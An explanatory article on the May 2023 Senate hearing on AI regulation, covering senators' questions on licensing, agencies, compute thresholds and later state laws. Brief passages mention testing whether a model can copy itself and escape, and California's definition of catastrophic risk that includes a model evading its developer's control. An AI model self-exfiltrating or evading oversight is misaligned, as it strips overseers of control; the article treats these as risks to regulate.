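# How senators questioned Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery and Gary Marcus on AI regulation, 16 May 2023

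## The hearing and Durbin's claim that it was historic

On 16 May 2023 the US Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held a hearing on what rules Congress should write for artificial intelligence (AI). Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. ChatGPT, the chatbot that had made the subject urgent, was less than six months old. Blumenthal opened by playing a short speech written by ChatGPT and spoken in a clone of his voice, which software had made from his Senate speeches. He called the session the first of a series "intended to write the rules of AI", and the subcommittee met again on 25 July for *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation*.

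Three witnesses testified under oath. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed in his prepared *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) that the government consider requiring a licence or registration for AI models above a certain level of capability. The *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023) argued for "precision regulation", which would regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk, not the technology itself. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had founded AI companies, wanted independent scientists to examine systems before wide release and, eventually, an international AI safety body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

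A licence here means official permission to develop or release an AI system, which the issuing agency can withdraw. Altman proposed a capability threshold, which is based on what a model can do. The main alternative is a compute threshold, which is based on how much computation was used to train the model.

Each senator had seven minutes for questions and answers, which explains much of the interrupting. Lindsey Graham gave Altman one minute to discuss AI's effect on warfare, and Marsha Blackburn's time ran out while Altman was mid-sentence on privacy. Nine of the subcommittee's eleven members attended. Four other senators from the full Judiciary Committee joined them: its chair, Richard Durbin, its senior Republican, Graham, and two Democrats, Cory Booker and Peter Welch. After the first round, Blumenthal, Hawley and Booker took a second turn. Hawley used his to propose a private right of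 action, a statutory right for harmed individuals to sue without waiting for a regulator.

| | Senator | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Richard Blumenthal (D, Connecticut) | Independent testing and labels; jobs |
| 2 | Josh Hawley (R, Missouri) | Models that predict and sway voters |
| 3 | Richard Durbin (D, Illinois) | Lessons of social media; who could regulate AI |
| 4 | Marsha Blackburn (R, Tennessee) | Musicians' rights and consent |
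| 5 | Amy Klobuchar (D, Minnesota) | False election information; local news |
| 6 | Lindsey Graham (R, South Carolina) | Lawsuits, licences and an agency |
| 7 | Christopher Coons (D, Delaware) | Giving models values; the EU's approach |
| 8 | John Kennedy (R, Louisiana) | Which rules each witness would write |
| 9 | Mazie Hirono (D, Hawaii) | Harmful content; how licensing would work |
| 10 | Alex Padilla (D, California) | Languages other than English |
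| 11 | Jon Ossoff (D, Georgia) | What a law should cover; privacy; children |
| 12 | Cory Booker (D, New Jersey) | Concentration of corporate power |
| 13 | Peter Welch (D, Vermont) | The perils of a new agency |

After the hearing, Durbin and Blumenthal also sent questions to all three witnesses, Kennedy sent questions to Altman and Marcus, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had not attended, sent questions only to Altman. The witnesses' written answers date from June 2023. The US Government Publishing Office printed them with the transcript in the official record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), numbered S. Hrg. 118-037.

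### Fears, elections and values

Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, said that jobs were his own "biggest nightmare", and asked what Altman's was. Altman responded by talking about employment. He called GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, "a tool, not a creature", and said it was good at tasks, not whole jobs. He said it would automate some jobs away entirely and that better ones would follow.

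Marcus challenged that. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with the broad abilities of a human mind, to replace a large fraction of human jobs, perhaps in fifty years. He also doubted that employment was Altman's worst fear, and said that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is".

Altman named his fear only now, when Blumenthal invited him to. He feared that the AI industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many ways, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". The answer was thin, because Altman described no mechanism and did not return to the threat to humanity's existence that Blumenthal had quoted back to him. Blumenthal thanked him and moved on. Altman was more specific later that morning, when Kennedy asked for rules and he mentioned testing whether a model can copy itself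 and escape.

Hawley cited a paper from MIT and Google in which language models, adapted to the news that particular groups consume, predicted how those groups would answer opinion surveys. He asked what would happen when campaigns, companies or foreign governments used such predictions to choose messages that would move voters. Altman called this "one of my areas of greatest concern" and extended the concern to models that persuade people in one-to-one conversation. He wanted people to know when they were talking to an AI, and he expected the public to adapt as it had to doctored photographs, though this would be "like that, but on steroids".

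The paper Hawley cited covered predicting survey answers but not changing votes. Marcus described a study in which opinionated chatbots shifted their users' views, though he noted that it had not yet passed peer review. His larger complaint was that nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 had been trained on, so outsiders could not tell which way it might lean.

Hawley then asked about models that could learn exactly what keeps each person looking at a screen by training on the personal data that social media companies hold. Altman agreed that this was a worry with other companies, but said OpenAI did not depend on advertising and would be glad if people used its product less, because it was short of chips. Marcus said that OpenAI was now working for Microsoft, and that he did not know Microsoft's intentions.

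Klobuchar, who chaired the committee that handles election law, gave a more everyday example. Her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in a Lutheran church in Bloomington, Minnesota, and where voters should go instead. ChatGPT directed them to 1234 Elm Street, an address it had made up. Altman replied that ChatGPT differed from social media because one person uses it alone, can check the result and can ask for another. He said that OpenAI's model refused some requests and that the company watched for anyone producing such tweets in bulk, "even if generating one tweet is okay". Monitoring for volume may catch a propagandist, but it doesn't help a well-meaning user who passes on a wrong address in a single tweet, as in Klobuchar's example. Altman's only answer to that problem was that users could check the result themselves.

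Coons asked how developers make a model safe. In one method, people pick out harmful content and developers train the model to avoid it. In another, called constitutional AI, developers give the model written principles to guide its choices. Coons wanted to know whether explicit principles would work better. Altman spent much of his answer on why OpenAI releases its systems. He argued that the public and its institutions need time to get used to the technology while it is still weak, and that building something very powerful in secret and then "dropping it on the world all at once" would go badly. With two and a half minutes left, Coons steered him back to the question. Altman said that giving models values at the start was extremely important, but that training on human feedback was "another way of doing that same thing", and he declined to rank the two methods. He cared more about who chooses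 the values, and said that society should set wide limits and users should choose within them.

Coons asked Montgomery about the European Union's AI Act, then still a bill, which sorted AI products by level of risk. She called it "very consistent" with precision regulation and said that the data and performance of any algorithm used in elections should be disclosed. She added that existing regulators could act now. Coons objected that those regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed. Montgomery agreed at once, which implied that they should be strengthened, a case she had not made in her opening statement. When Coons asked which international body should lead, and suggested the UN's climate science panel as a model, Marcus mentioned the UN, UNESCO and the OECD and said that he was not qualified to choose.

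### "Plead with us to regulate them"

Most of the senators compared AI to social media, where they thought Congress had acted too late or not at all. Durbin spoke from that regret when he called the hearing historic, saying he could not recall people from large corporations who would "come before us and plead with us to regulate them". He said many senators had built careers on opposing regulation, but he was now hearing "stop me before I innovate again". He contrasted this with Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. He saw that provision as the product of an age when government stood aside.

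Durbin stated that such a request was new and, by using the word "plead", implied that the companies were sincere.

Montgomery disputed the novelty within minutes. When Durbin asked her to explain "the difference in thinking from the past and now", she said "This is not a new position" and that IBM had wanted precision regulation for years. IBM had taken this position by January 2020, when it first issued *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Hagemann and Leclerc, 2023). The paper proposed dividing responsibility between those who develop an AI system and those who put it to use. On 21 January 2020, *The next frontier in tech policy* (Brody and Carville, 2020) covered IBM's push for rules against bias, and in Route Fifty's *IBM calls for AI standards, regulation* (2020) the company's head of government affairs called regulation of AI "the next frontier". CIO Dive reported that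 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had also called for AI regulation that week, in a newspaper article, and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the world should not wait for the technology to mature.

Durbin had said "come before us", so his claim did not cover statements made in a newspaper column or at a Swiss ski resort. But on 10 April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook appeared before a joint hearing of two Senate committees, including Judiciary. Graham asked whether his company welcomed regulation. "I think if it is the right regulation, then yes," Zuckerberg answered, according to the U.S. Senate's transcript. Barajas (2018), in *Zuckerberg says Facebook is open to regulation*, reported the exchange the same day. Graham then asked for proposals. Zuckerberg promised them, and Facebook later wrote that it would be happy to "review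 any proposed legislation and provide comments". Facebook offered much less than Altman did in 2023, although it already supported one bill, Klobuchar's on disclosure of political advertisements.

In *Congress Should Not Accommodate OpenAI's Regulatory Requests*, the columnist Benjamin Ayanian challenged Durbin's use of "historic". He wrote that big companies ask for regulation all the time, citing Facebook's 2021 advertising campaign for internet rules and Amazon's lobbying for a $15 minimum wage. His general point was right, though the wage example is a loose fit because it doesn't involve regulating Amazon's technology.

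Altman's request for regulation was unusual, but not the first of its kind. The better argument for Durbin's claim is its timing. Axios' *AI leaders* noted that technology companies had usually asked for rules after their products caused an outcry, whereas some AI companies were asking early in the technology's spread. Zuckerberg in 2018 was answering for the misuse of data on up to 87 million people. Altman had no comparable scandal behind him, and he was asking for a licence that an agency could take away, which is stronger than privacy rules.

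Altman's sincerity is harder to judge. Ayanian thought that OpenAI wanted licences to burden its competitors, because a large company can absorb compliance costs that a start-up may not be able to. Axios found the same fear inside the industry, that early rules would lock in the leaders. A related worry is regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the regulator that is supposed to supervise them. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* offered a milder reading, that a company which expects regulation does well to look welcoming and help shape it. Altman could have thought licences necessary even if they protected OpenAI from competition, so the argument about barriers is a stronger objection to the policy than to his sincerity.

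People in the room thought Altman was sincere. Marcus, who was sitting next to him and had criticised OpenAI in his opening statement, said Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically". Blumenthal, closing the hearing, sensed a willingness to take part that was "genuine and authentic". But just before that, he had said that the industries that usually came to see him claimed "we're all in favor of rules, but not those rules", and in practice disliked every rule.

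That suggests testing whether a company still wants regulation when a specific rule is proposed. Montgomery raised her own "not those rules" objection, since her prepared testimony called it "a serious error" to regulate AI apart from its uses, though IBM had consistently held that position since 2020. Altman later did worse by this measure. In 2023 he told Kennedy that he would require models to pass specific safety tests before release. At a Senate hearing in 2025, he said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry and asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", according to a summary quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. He may have changed his mind, but Blumenthal's description fits his 2025 position rather well.

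Press reports remarked on how gently the senators had treated Altman. Courthouse News called the mood cooperative. Quartz quoted a Washington Post reporter who found the hearing "much less combative" than the first appearances of Zuckerberg, Pichai, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Jack Dorsey of Twitter. It also quoted a technology journalist who called the contrast with social media executives "night and day", and mentioned a private dinner the evening before at which Altman reportedly spoke to some 60 lawmakers.

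Individual senators show the same contrast. Kennedy had told Zuckerberg "Your user agreement sucks" (Bloomberg, *Senators Tell Facebook CEO the Days of Self-Regulation May End*, 2018), but he told Altman and the other witnesses that "this is your chance, folks, to tell us how to get this right". Durbin, who called the 2023 hearing historic, was sarcastic with social media executives in January 2024, observing that several of their companies had "coincidentally" improved child safety in the week before they had to testify (Fortune, 2024). Unlike Altman in May 2023, those executives had years of documented harm to answer for.

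The senators were not equally warm to all three witnesses. Montgomery got the roughest treatment, from Graham, who repeatedly interrupted her after she said she did not think AI needed its own agency.

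## Whether a new agency should license AI, and who would run it

Lindsey Graham argued for a licence. He told Marcus that there were three "time-tested ways" to protect consumers from a product: Congress passes a statute, injured people sue, or an agency supervises the makers. He reasoned that AI needed an agency because there was no statute for it and lawsuits, though perhaps possible, had not worked against social media companies.

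Graham wanted AI regulated like nuclear power. Nuclear plants can help with climate change, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses them and governs how companies build them. Graham thought AI was perhaps the most transformative technology ever, so its makers should need a licence too. The agency issuing licences should be "more nimble and smarter than Congress" and able to revoke them. The risk of losing its business would give a company a reason to be careful. Altman agreed with each point, and Marcus said "Absolutely" to the idea of an agency.

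Graham's other example was a ladder. If one fails, he said, you can sue the people who made it, and there are standards for making ladders. But nobody needs a licence to make one, so the example supports standards and lawsuits rather than licensing. Graham's case for licensing therefore depends heavily on whether AI is more like a reactor, and he assumed that it was. He used his last minute to ask whether AI could let a drone choose its own target, and Altman said it could but that "we shouldn't allow that".

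Montgomery was the only witness who did not favour a new agency. She wanted to "build on what we have in place already today", and when Graham asked whether there should be an agency for the technology itself, she said "I don't think so". She did accept that a few AI tools might "potentially" need licences. Soon afterwards she explained to Coons that she did not want the debate over a new agency to delay action on present risks. Marcus had already argued the opposite to Durbin. He said the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission could each respond in some ways, but the risks were so numerous and the field moved so fast that the country probably needed "a Cabinet-level organization" devoted solely to AI.

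Booker tried to persuade Montgomery that AI needed its own agency. He pointed out that several federal agencies regulate cars, covering emissions, road safety and trucking, and asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble agency that monitored AI. "Oh, absolutely. Yes," she said. Booker then asked her, for the record, whether she would encourage Congress to work out the right agency. She agreed, saying that Congress should understand the technology and its emerging risks, and have "the skills and resources in place" to regulate its uses.

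Montgomery's yes was weak, because everything on her list fits precision regulation and existing regulators could do all of it if Congress paid for the staff. Welch, who spoke next, still counted only two of the three witnesses in favour of an agency.

### Kennedy's three hypotheses

Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress do not understand AI, and that this may not stop them from enthusiastically regulating it in ways that damage it. He also asked them to assume that the AI community probably has a "berserk wing" that could use AI, on purpose or by accident, to kill everyone and "hurt us the entire time that we are dying". He then asked each witness to name, in plain English, two or three reforms they would make as "queen or king for a day".

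Montgomery answered first, and Kennedy pressed her to say what she meant by transparency, who would do the governing and which rules she wanted. She proposed that Congress define the highest-risk uses, and that companies disclose their training data and how their models perform, and assess the impact of their systems. She cited the EU's plan to outlaw some uses. Her proposals are coherent, but they would do little about what Kennedy called the "berserk wing" of the AI community, whose members are unlikely to comply.

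Marcus gave Kennedy the three proposals he had asked for. The first was a safety review before wide deployment, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out for medicines, because if a product is going to 100 million people "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". Kennedy called this a good idea, though he wasn't sure he agreed with it. The second was a nimble agency that would monitor systems after release and could recall them. The third was public funding for research into making AI trustworthy, because Marcus thought current technology was poor at behaving ethically or honestly.

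Altman's plan was the most complete:

1. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capability, could withdraw the licence, and would ensure that developers met safety standards.
2. Those standards would include tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape, and a model would have to pass specific tests before release.
3. Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether the model met the stated thresholds.

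Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. "I love my current job," Altman said, and the room laughed. Kennedy then asked whether other people were qualified, and accepted Altman's offer to send recommendations. Neither man remarked that it was odd to consider the head of a leading AI company as a regulator of his own industry, or to let him recommend one.

Kennedy then asked Altman about his pay. Altman said that he did not make a lot of money, that he was paid enough for health insurance, and that he had "no equity in OpenAI". Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent, and Altman replied that he was doing the work "because I love it".

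Altman's answer about equity came up again three years later, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman went to trial in California. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested that Altman had misled the Senate, according to Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*. According to The Mendocino Voice, the challenge was that Altman had told the senators he had no equity without disclosing his indirect interest. Altman confirmed in court that he had one through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he was running when he co-founded OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that he had repeatedly said he held no direct stake.

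His 2023 answer was therefore accurate only if "equity" meant shares he held directly. Kennedy was asking whether Altman stood to gain, and a full answer would have mentioned Y Combinator. The omission matters because a man with no money at stake is a more persuasive advocate for regulating his own company. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's shift away from its original form, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled the senators.

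### The list of tests

At the hearing, Kennedy asked Altman to send him the safety tests, and Altman said, "We will do that." Kennedy later asked in writing for a list of the dangerous-capability evaluations that OpenAI used, and for "a specific list of tests that a model has to pass" before release.

Altman replied on 22 June 2023, in *Questions for the Record*. He answered the first request fairly, enclosing the GPT-4 System Card, OpenAI's published account of the model's risks, and giving the pages that listed safety challenges, evaluations and remedies. For the second, he described a process in which OpenAI tested new models extensively and small changes less, and a safety board reviewed models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones. Sometimes OpenAI set a numerical target, such as the share of outputs in a risk category that a model had to refuse. At others it used "more holistic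 and qualitative criteria", such as whether the company's understanding of the risks had stabilized.

Kennedy did not get his list, most likely because OpenAI had no fixed list to send. That may have been sensible for a company whose models kept changing, but it left the plan Altman had described five weeks earlier incomplete, because the plan needed tests with pass marks that an outsider could check. An agency that refused a licence because the applicant's understanding had not yet "converged" would have trouble defending the decision in court.

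The written answers were softer in other ways. Altman still supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future generations of the most capable models, and compared them to air travel, banking and drug manufacturing. But he wrote only that licensees "could be required" to assess risks before release, and he did not mention a new agency.

*Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023) gave more detail about how an agency might work. A company planning a large release would submit a safety case, an argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Outside experts would evaluate it and could demand more data or further safeguards. Small research releases would need little more than registration. Marcus said he was no expert on the structure of agencies, but suggested starting from the FDA's organisation chart, with a commissioner at the top and directors for different kinds of AI or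 for particular risks, such as cybercrime. At the hearing, he had given Hirono the example of Auto-GPT, a program that outsiders built after OpenAI let ChatGPT connect to other software. It could use the internet and work with source code, and Marcus thought an external agency should want reassurance about cybersecurity before anyone released such a program.

### What could go wrong with an agency

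No witness replied directly to Kennedy's second hypothesis, that Congress might damage the technology. Welch returned to it near the end of the first round. He was already convinced that Congress could not keep up with technology and that "we absolutely have to have an agency", just as Congress had once created commissions for the railroads and Wall Street. But he accepted that regulation could become cumbersome, and asked what perils to avoid.

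Altman named two risks of regulation. It might slow American companies so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". It might also impose a burden that OpenAI could carry but a smaller company could not, which he said was "clearly a way that regulation has gone". His critics were making this second objection to his own proposal, and he raised it unprompted. He wanted to put the pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and to spare small developers. That would work only if Congress could draw the line between the two groups in the right place.

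Marcus also warned of regulatory capture. He said an agency might look busy while nothing really happened, and its rules might simply "keep out the little players". Montgomery feared that debating an agency would let companies escape responsibility for harm they were already causing, and she wanted them held accountable "agency or no agency".

Hawley went further on regulatory capture in the second round, saying that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and that this had been the history of American government for a hundred years. He preferred to let people sue. The witnesses argued with him about lawsuits but did not answer his point about capture. Marcus came closest, in other exchanges, when he asked for independent scientists to review systems and for an enforcement arm that could inspect models and their data. Outside reviewers would make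 capture harder to hide, though companies would then have a reason to win over the reviewers too.

Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for twenty years, was more worried about competence. Congress could create ten new agencies, he said, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them". He reckoned that government regulation had five failures for every success, and his examples included the FDA, which Marcus had offered as a model, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Altman had suggested as one. He wasn't against a new agency, and said in closing that the slowness of Congress might be a reason to have one, but he objected to creating one without enough resources. Montgomery had agreed with Coons that existing regulators were already short of resources, so the objection applies just as much to her alternative of relying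 on them.

Durbin said that even a great American agency would have no power over "what's going to bombard us from outside the United States". Marcus wanted a global body but admitted that he was not the person to work out the diplomacy. He argued that companies had a reason to support one, because models are expensive to train and nobody wants to train a separate version for each of 190 countries. Altman cited the IAEA as a precedent. He said the United States could set standards that other countries would have to work with, because only a limited number of chips were good enough to train leading models and the United States had power over the companies in that supply chain.

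Graham pressed the same point about China, saying that without it "you'll never quite get this right". Altman answered that a world organisation might not be needed as long as some set of controls had global effect. Welch preferred to settle American rules first and negotiate afterwards.

Of these replies, only Altman's about chips described how an American rule could reach a foreign developer. That approach depends on the best systems staying scarce, which OpenAI no longer expects. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that models from around the world, including open ones that anyone can download, would increasingly approach the current frontier.

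### What became of the idea

Several of the senators proposed an agency. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Welch told the hearing that he had introduced a House bill for a digital commission in 2022 and would bring it back. Two days later, he and Michael Bennet of Colorado introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act in the Senate. In July 2023 Graham joined Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, in a bill for a Digital Consumer Protection Commission. The bill closely followed his argument at the hearing by including licences that the commission could revoke, but these were for the largest online platforms, not AI models.

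Blumenthal and Hawley came closest to what Altman had described. Their September 2023 framework, an outline rather than a bill, called for an independent oversight body to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. It also called for strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, evidently because of Hawley's earlier objection. In September 2025 the two senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a testing programme before release. By then they had settled for an existing department, and the bill assigned the programme to the Department of Energy.

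None of these proposals became law. Congress had still not enacted a federal framework for AI by September 2026, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

By May 2025, Altman had dropped the first item on his list, a licensing agency, and told the Senate Commerce Committee that he opposed mandatory vetting. The first danger he had named to Welch in 2023 was that regulation could slow American companies down. He raised it then as a reason to design the agency carefully, but by 2025 it had become his reason for opposing a licence.

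He took the same position in June 2026. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he was urging lawmakers to reject any requirement for federal sign-off. He asked them instead for more money for testing at the Department of Commerce, and for government scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. President Trump had just signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit models for up to 30 days of testing before full release. Altman was now asking for the kind of expertise that Blumenthal had warned in 2023 a regulator might lack, but he opposed giving the government the power to require approval.

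OpenAI set out the details that week in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). The company wanted Congress to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small body within the Department of Commerce, the main federal institution for the safety of the most advanced models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, pointed out that the center would have to evaluate models before release but could not block one, and that a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be only as strong as the center's staffing, and Blumenthal had raised the same concern. In return for federal rules, Congress would override state laws on the subject, as Zvi noted in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

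By September OpenAI's tone was more urgent. Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" that would apply only to the few leading laboratories, and asked Congress to act before it adjourned. He also wanted governments to set shared safety standards for when development should slow or stop. Someone would have to enforce those standards, and an authority that could order a company to stop would have much of the power Graham had wanted. Lehane did not say who should enforce them, and he did not mention licences. Six days later Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reported that Altman had promised OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress.

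The third part of the plan Altman gave Kennedy in May 2023, a requirement for independent audits, has lasted best. On 15 September 2026 Lehane endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would make the largest AI companies submit their models to outside auditors. This was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

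## Which systems would need a licence, and who could be sued

Mazie Hirono could not picture the licensing scheme that Altman and Marcus wanted. A fake photograph of New York police arresting Donald Trump had gone viral, and she asked Altman whether he would consider it harmful. He had just said that GPT-4 refuses to produce violent content, encouragement of self-harm, and adult content, which OpenAI blocked entirely because it couldn't reliably separate the harmless kind from the rest. The Trump photograph fitted none of these categories. Altman suggested requiring all generated images to be labelled as generated. Hirono replied that "you don't need an entire licensing scheme" for that.

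Altman agreed, saying that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to AGI. This was a large concession, because most of the harms that senators described that morning, such as invented polling places and cloned voices, came from systems already in use, which his proposed licence would not have covered.

Hirono had a different objection to Montgomery's precision regulation. A person can ask a chatbot for a joke and then ask it for help with an election fraud, and she did not see how a law based on uses could treat the two differently. She ran out of time before Montgomery could answer. IBM's approach offers a partial answer, since a law could punish the fraudster and impose disclosure rules on anyone who deploys AI in an election. But the developer of a general chatbot releases it for every purpose at once, so rules about particular uses would require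 little of the developer. Booker later raised a related problem with Montgomery's plan to define the highest-risk uses, saying "We don't know all of them."

Alex Padilla's questions helped Montgomery more. He pointed out that AI was already in every smartphone, in features such as autocorrect, and asked which other applications lawmakers should remember. Montgomery said that AI could do much more than generate content, which was why she wanted to regulate it where it touches people. A bank's credit-scoring model, for example, may be small and have no alarming abilities, so a licence requirement for the most powerful models would not cover it, but it can still lead the bank to wrongly refuse someone a loan.

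### Compute or capability

Jon Ossoff told Altman that any law would need a section defining its scope, and asked him to "take a stab at it". Altman wanted to leave room for start-ups, researchers and open-source developers, and to license only systems above some threshold. He suggested two ways to set that threshold.

The easiest, he said, was a compute threshold. Training a model consists of an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and for a standard language model a common estimate of the total is:

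operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁶ operations. A developer can calculate this before training starts, and so can tell whether it needs a licence. But compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do. Altman said that the threshold would have to change, and might have to fall as developers found more efficient algorithms. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given level of ability, a developer could use it to match the ability of a model at the threshold with half the compute, and would not need a licence.

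Altman preferred a capability threshold, which he called harder to do but more accurate. The law would list certain abilities, and any model that had them would need a licence. This targets dangerous abilities directly, but a developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. That is awkward for Altman's proposal, because his opening statement had suggested licensing the development of models as well as their release.

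Ossoff asked which capabilities should mean that a system needs a licence. Altman wanted to send a considered answer later, but after Ossoff reminded him that his answer would not be law, he named the ability to "persuade, manipulate, influence a person's behavior or a person's beliefs" and the ability to help create novel biological agents.

The biological example is a plausible legal test, because experts can measure how much a model helps with specific laboratory problems. The persuasion example is far too broad. Chatbots had already shifted users' opinions in the study Marcus described to Hawley, so Altman's test, read literally, would have covered chatbots already on the market. Yet he had told Hirono shortly before that licensing wasn't meant for them.

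Ossoff then raised a distinction that the other senators had missed, asking whether the law would forbid anyone to deploy software capable of a given act or forbid only the act itself. Under the first rule, a company would break the law by releasing a model that could help design a pathogen, even if nobody ever asked it to, while someone would break the second rule only by using the model that way. Altman wanted both rules and said he believed in "defense in depth".

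For some of the dangers, only the second kind of rule would work. Ossoff imagined police asking a judge for a search warrant because a model had predicted what a particular person would do. Altman said that nobody should be prosecuted on the basis of an AI system's output. Such a rule would govern how police and courts use a tool, and it would be needed however weak the tool was.

Altman improvised a definition at the hearing. In written answers five weeks later, he supported licensing for future models likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe", but listed "precisely how to define such models" among the open questions. He did not repeat either of his two earlier examples.

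Hawley asked about a simpler threshold, from an open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Marcus had signed it, but said he took it "spiritually, not literally" and would rather pause deployment to something like 100 million people until developers had made a good case for safety. Altman said OpenAI had waited more than six months to release GPT-4 and had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six. He thought a fixed-length pause was the wrong idea because nobody had said what would happen when it ended, and he preferred audits and safety standards that a model must meet before training. But he expected that OpenAI would one day find something it didn't understand and need to stop. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Blumenthal warned that foreign rivals would not wait, and Booker said "Nobody's pausing". Marcus agreed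 with Booker and said he had signed to draw attention to the problem.

### The lines that lawmakers drew

American states have since used training compute to decide which models to regulate. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two thresholds. New York originally defined large developers by compute, but according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the state replaced that test with California's revenue test and cut its maximum penalties by 90%.

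The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines the approaches. It regulates particular uses according to their risk, as Montgomery wanted, and also presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can extend the designation to models below the threshold because of their capabilities or number of users.

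| Law | Compute threshold | Who has the heaviest duties | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
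| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models with systemic risk | No fixed number of days | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the model the senators were discussing, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That would put it above the European threshold and well below the American one, which is ten times higher.

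The state laws include a weaker form of the capability threshold Altman preferred. California requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The state therefore sets the compute threshold and defines catastrophic risk, but the company chooses the capability thresholds. The definition covers Altman's biological example but does not list persuasion.

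California also planned for the problem Altman had warned about, that a compute threshold would go out of date. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute is easier than capability to predict and verify, which is probably why legislators chose it despite its faults.

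None of the three states requires approval of a model before release. New York comes closest to requiring a licence. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts but not the safety of its model, so the requirement is closer to business registration than to a safety licence. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

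Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It was the first of these state laws to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. The auditors will examine whether a developer complies with the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Altman's proposal to Kennedy was broader, because he wanted experts to judge whether the model itself had met stated safety thresholds.

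### "Can I sue you?"

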